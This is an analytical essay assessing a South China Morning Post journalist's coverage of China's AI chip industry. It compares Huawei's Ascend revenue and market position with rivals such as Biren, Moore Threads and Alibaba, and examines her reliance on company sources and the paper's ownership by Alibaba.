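Cao states her view most clearly in the June story on custom chips. "The fight is no longer about finding a single Nvidia clone," she wrote, but about a range of Chinese chips that can reliably support models from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

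Her choice of stories supports the same conclusion. On 27 February she reported that Moore Threads, whose founder used to work at Nvidia, had made its S5000 chip compatible with Alibaba's latest Qwen models. Compatibility means that the models will run on the chip, not that Alibaba has bought any. In April she covered Dishan Technology, a Shanghai start-up that had reportedly designed an AI chip for a 2-nanometre process, far finer than anything SMIC can manufacture.

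Still, some evidence suggests that she places Huawei first. She names it first in most of her lists and gives it a kind of attention that its rivals don't get. In *Can Huawei's 'chip queen' help China beat the US tech blockade?*, Cao and Iris Deng (2026) profiled He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's semiconductor business, who had reappeared in public after seven years. They described her absence as a symbol of the company's struggle under American sanctions. The joint 2025 story on the Ascend road map also treated Huawei's plans as important for the whole country.

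Other journalists are blunter. Her colleague Patrick wrote in June that Ascend was "central to Beijing's effort to build a self-reliant AI industry". The Straits Times made the judgement in its headline, *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). But journalists now use the label rather loosely. Global Times applied it to Moore Threads in *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026), much as Jiang and Cao had applied it to Biren and Iluvatar.

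### Huawei's share of the market

A reader who sees both Huawei and Biren described as alternatives to Nvidia could easily miss how much larger Huawei's AI chip business is. Jiang and Cao reported that Biren's revenue tripled in 2025 to 1.03 billion yuan ($149 million). Zijing Wu of the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI chips that year and expected about $12 billion in 2026. Huawei's AI chip revenue in 2025 was therefore about 50 times Biren's total revenue.

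Alibaba is a more serious rival. Sinolytics cites reports that Alibaba has delivered more than 560,000 of its Zhenwu M890 chips. That would be more than a third of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026, but a proper comparison would require knowing how fast each chip is and over what period Alibaba delivered its chips. In September Alibaba introduced a successor, the V900.

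Eric Xu made the boldest claim for Huawei at the September round table, where he said that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China on Huawei's figures, though it was "pretty hard to collect data" on Nvidia's share. Huawei has not published those figures and is not a neutral source. Independent reports also show Huawei gaining on Nvidia, but they are less clear that it is ahead. DIGITIMES reported in October that Nvidia's share of AI chips in Chinese data centres had fallen by 34 per cent in the first half of 2026, and that its lead over Huawei had shrunk by 80 per cent in a year, which would still leave Nvidia ahead.

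Both claims may be right if they cover different periods or count different things. ServerNews reported that Nvidia began shipping small batches of the H200 to China in its second quarter, worth less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue. An estimate that puts Nvidia ahead probably includes older chips or chips that reached China by other routes. Xu's claim is quite plausible for new, legal sales in the second half of 2026.

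It would be a victory over a largely absent competitor, though. Xu said that Huawei's chips "may be less advanced" and that their advantage was assured supply. He also said Huawei couldn't meet demand even within China. This shortage is the best argument for Cao's approach, because customers who can't get enough Ascend chips have to buy from someone else. Huawei is the leading Chinese supplier, well ahead of most rivals, but it can't supply the market alone. Cao's stories convey this limit better than they convey Huawei's lead.

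On 11 May, before Trump's visit to Beijing, Cao and Ji Siqi published "China's AI ascent leaves Trump a stark choice: escalate or relax chip controls?" The outcome has turned out to depend partly on Beijing as well. According to ServerNews, Chinese officials had begun pushing companies towards local chips while Nvidia was still waiting for permission to sell the H200. If Beijing discourages purchases of Nvidia's chips, relaxing the controls won't restore the company's old position, and Huawei will keep customers it might lose in open competition.

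### Her sources, and the paper's owner

Cao relies heavily on company announcements. Her Moore Threads story is based on the company's statement, though it presents the compatibility as fact in the first sentence and attributes it only in the second. Her report on Alibaba's cluster is based on an Alibaba announcement and puts the phrase "fully domestic" in quotation marks. She attributes the claim about Dishan's chip, which came from the Shanghai Morning Post, to local media in both the headline and the text. For DeepSeek, which tells reporters very little, she used job postings, which are better evidence than rumour.

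Her doubts tend to concern money and manufacturing. The headline on Biren and Iluvatar includes the fact that "losses persist". In the profile of He Tingbo, Cao and Deng ask whether Huawei's new "scaling law", a plan to match 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031 without the most advanced machines, is a real advance or "even hype" that will fail in the factory. In July, Cao and Chen, in *What is a supernode*, questioned whether supernodes could quickly relieve China's shortage of computing power. They quoted Chen Daliang, who runs the computing provider Suanova, on the mistaken belief that "putting enough GPUs together makes a supernode". (GPUs are graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells.)

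The tech360.tv rewrite of the May story has the strongest criticism. Li Yangwei, a computing consultant in Beijing, says there will "certainly be some waste" in the rush to build clusters and expects many of the early companies to fail. Even he accepts the waste as a consequence of competing with the United States. These stories include little from independent chip tests like the ones Shan and Patel ran on the 950PR.

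Alibaba, which designs chips that compete with Huawei's, owns the South China Morning Post. Cao disclosed the ownership in a 24 February story about AI apps. Of the 50 stories in her feed at the paper, 12 name Alibaba in the headline or opening lines, and only the 24 February story includes the disclosure there. The openings of her stories on the Shaoguan cluster and on Moore Threads don't have it. However, the feed shows only the first few sentences of each story, and newspapers often put such notices further down.

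Alibaba's ownership of the paper is not, on its own, evidence that it influences what Cao writes. She often lists several Chinese chipmakers together, which puts Alibaba next to Huawei, but she gives similar treatment to Moore Threads, Biren and Hygon, which also compete with Alibaba's chips. Patrick and Feng, who work for the same paper, featured Ascend prominently. It is also unclear what coverage would suit Alibaba best, since according to Liu it was also placing bulk orders with Huawei.
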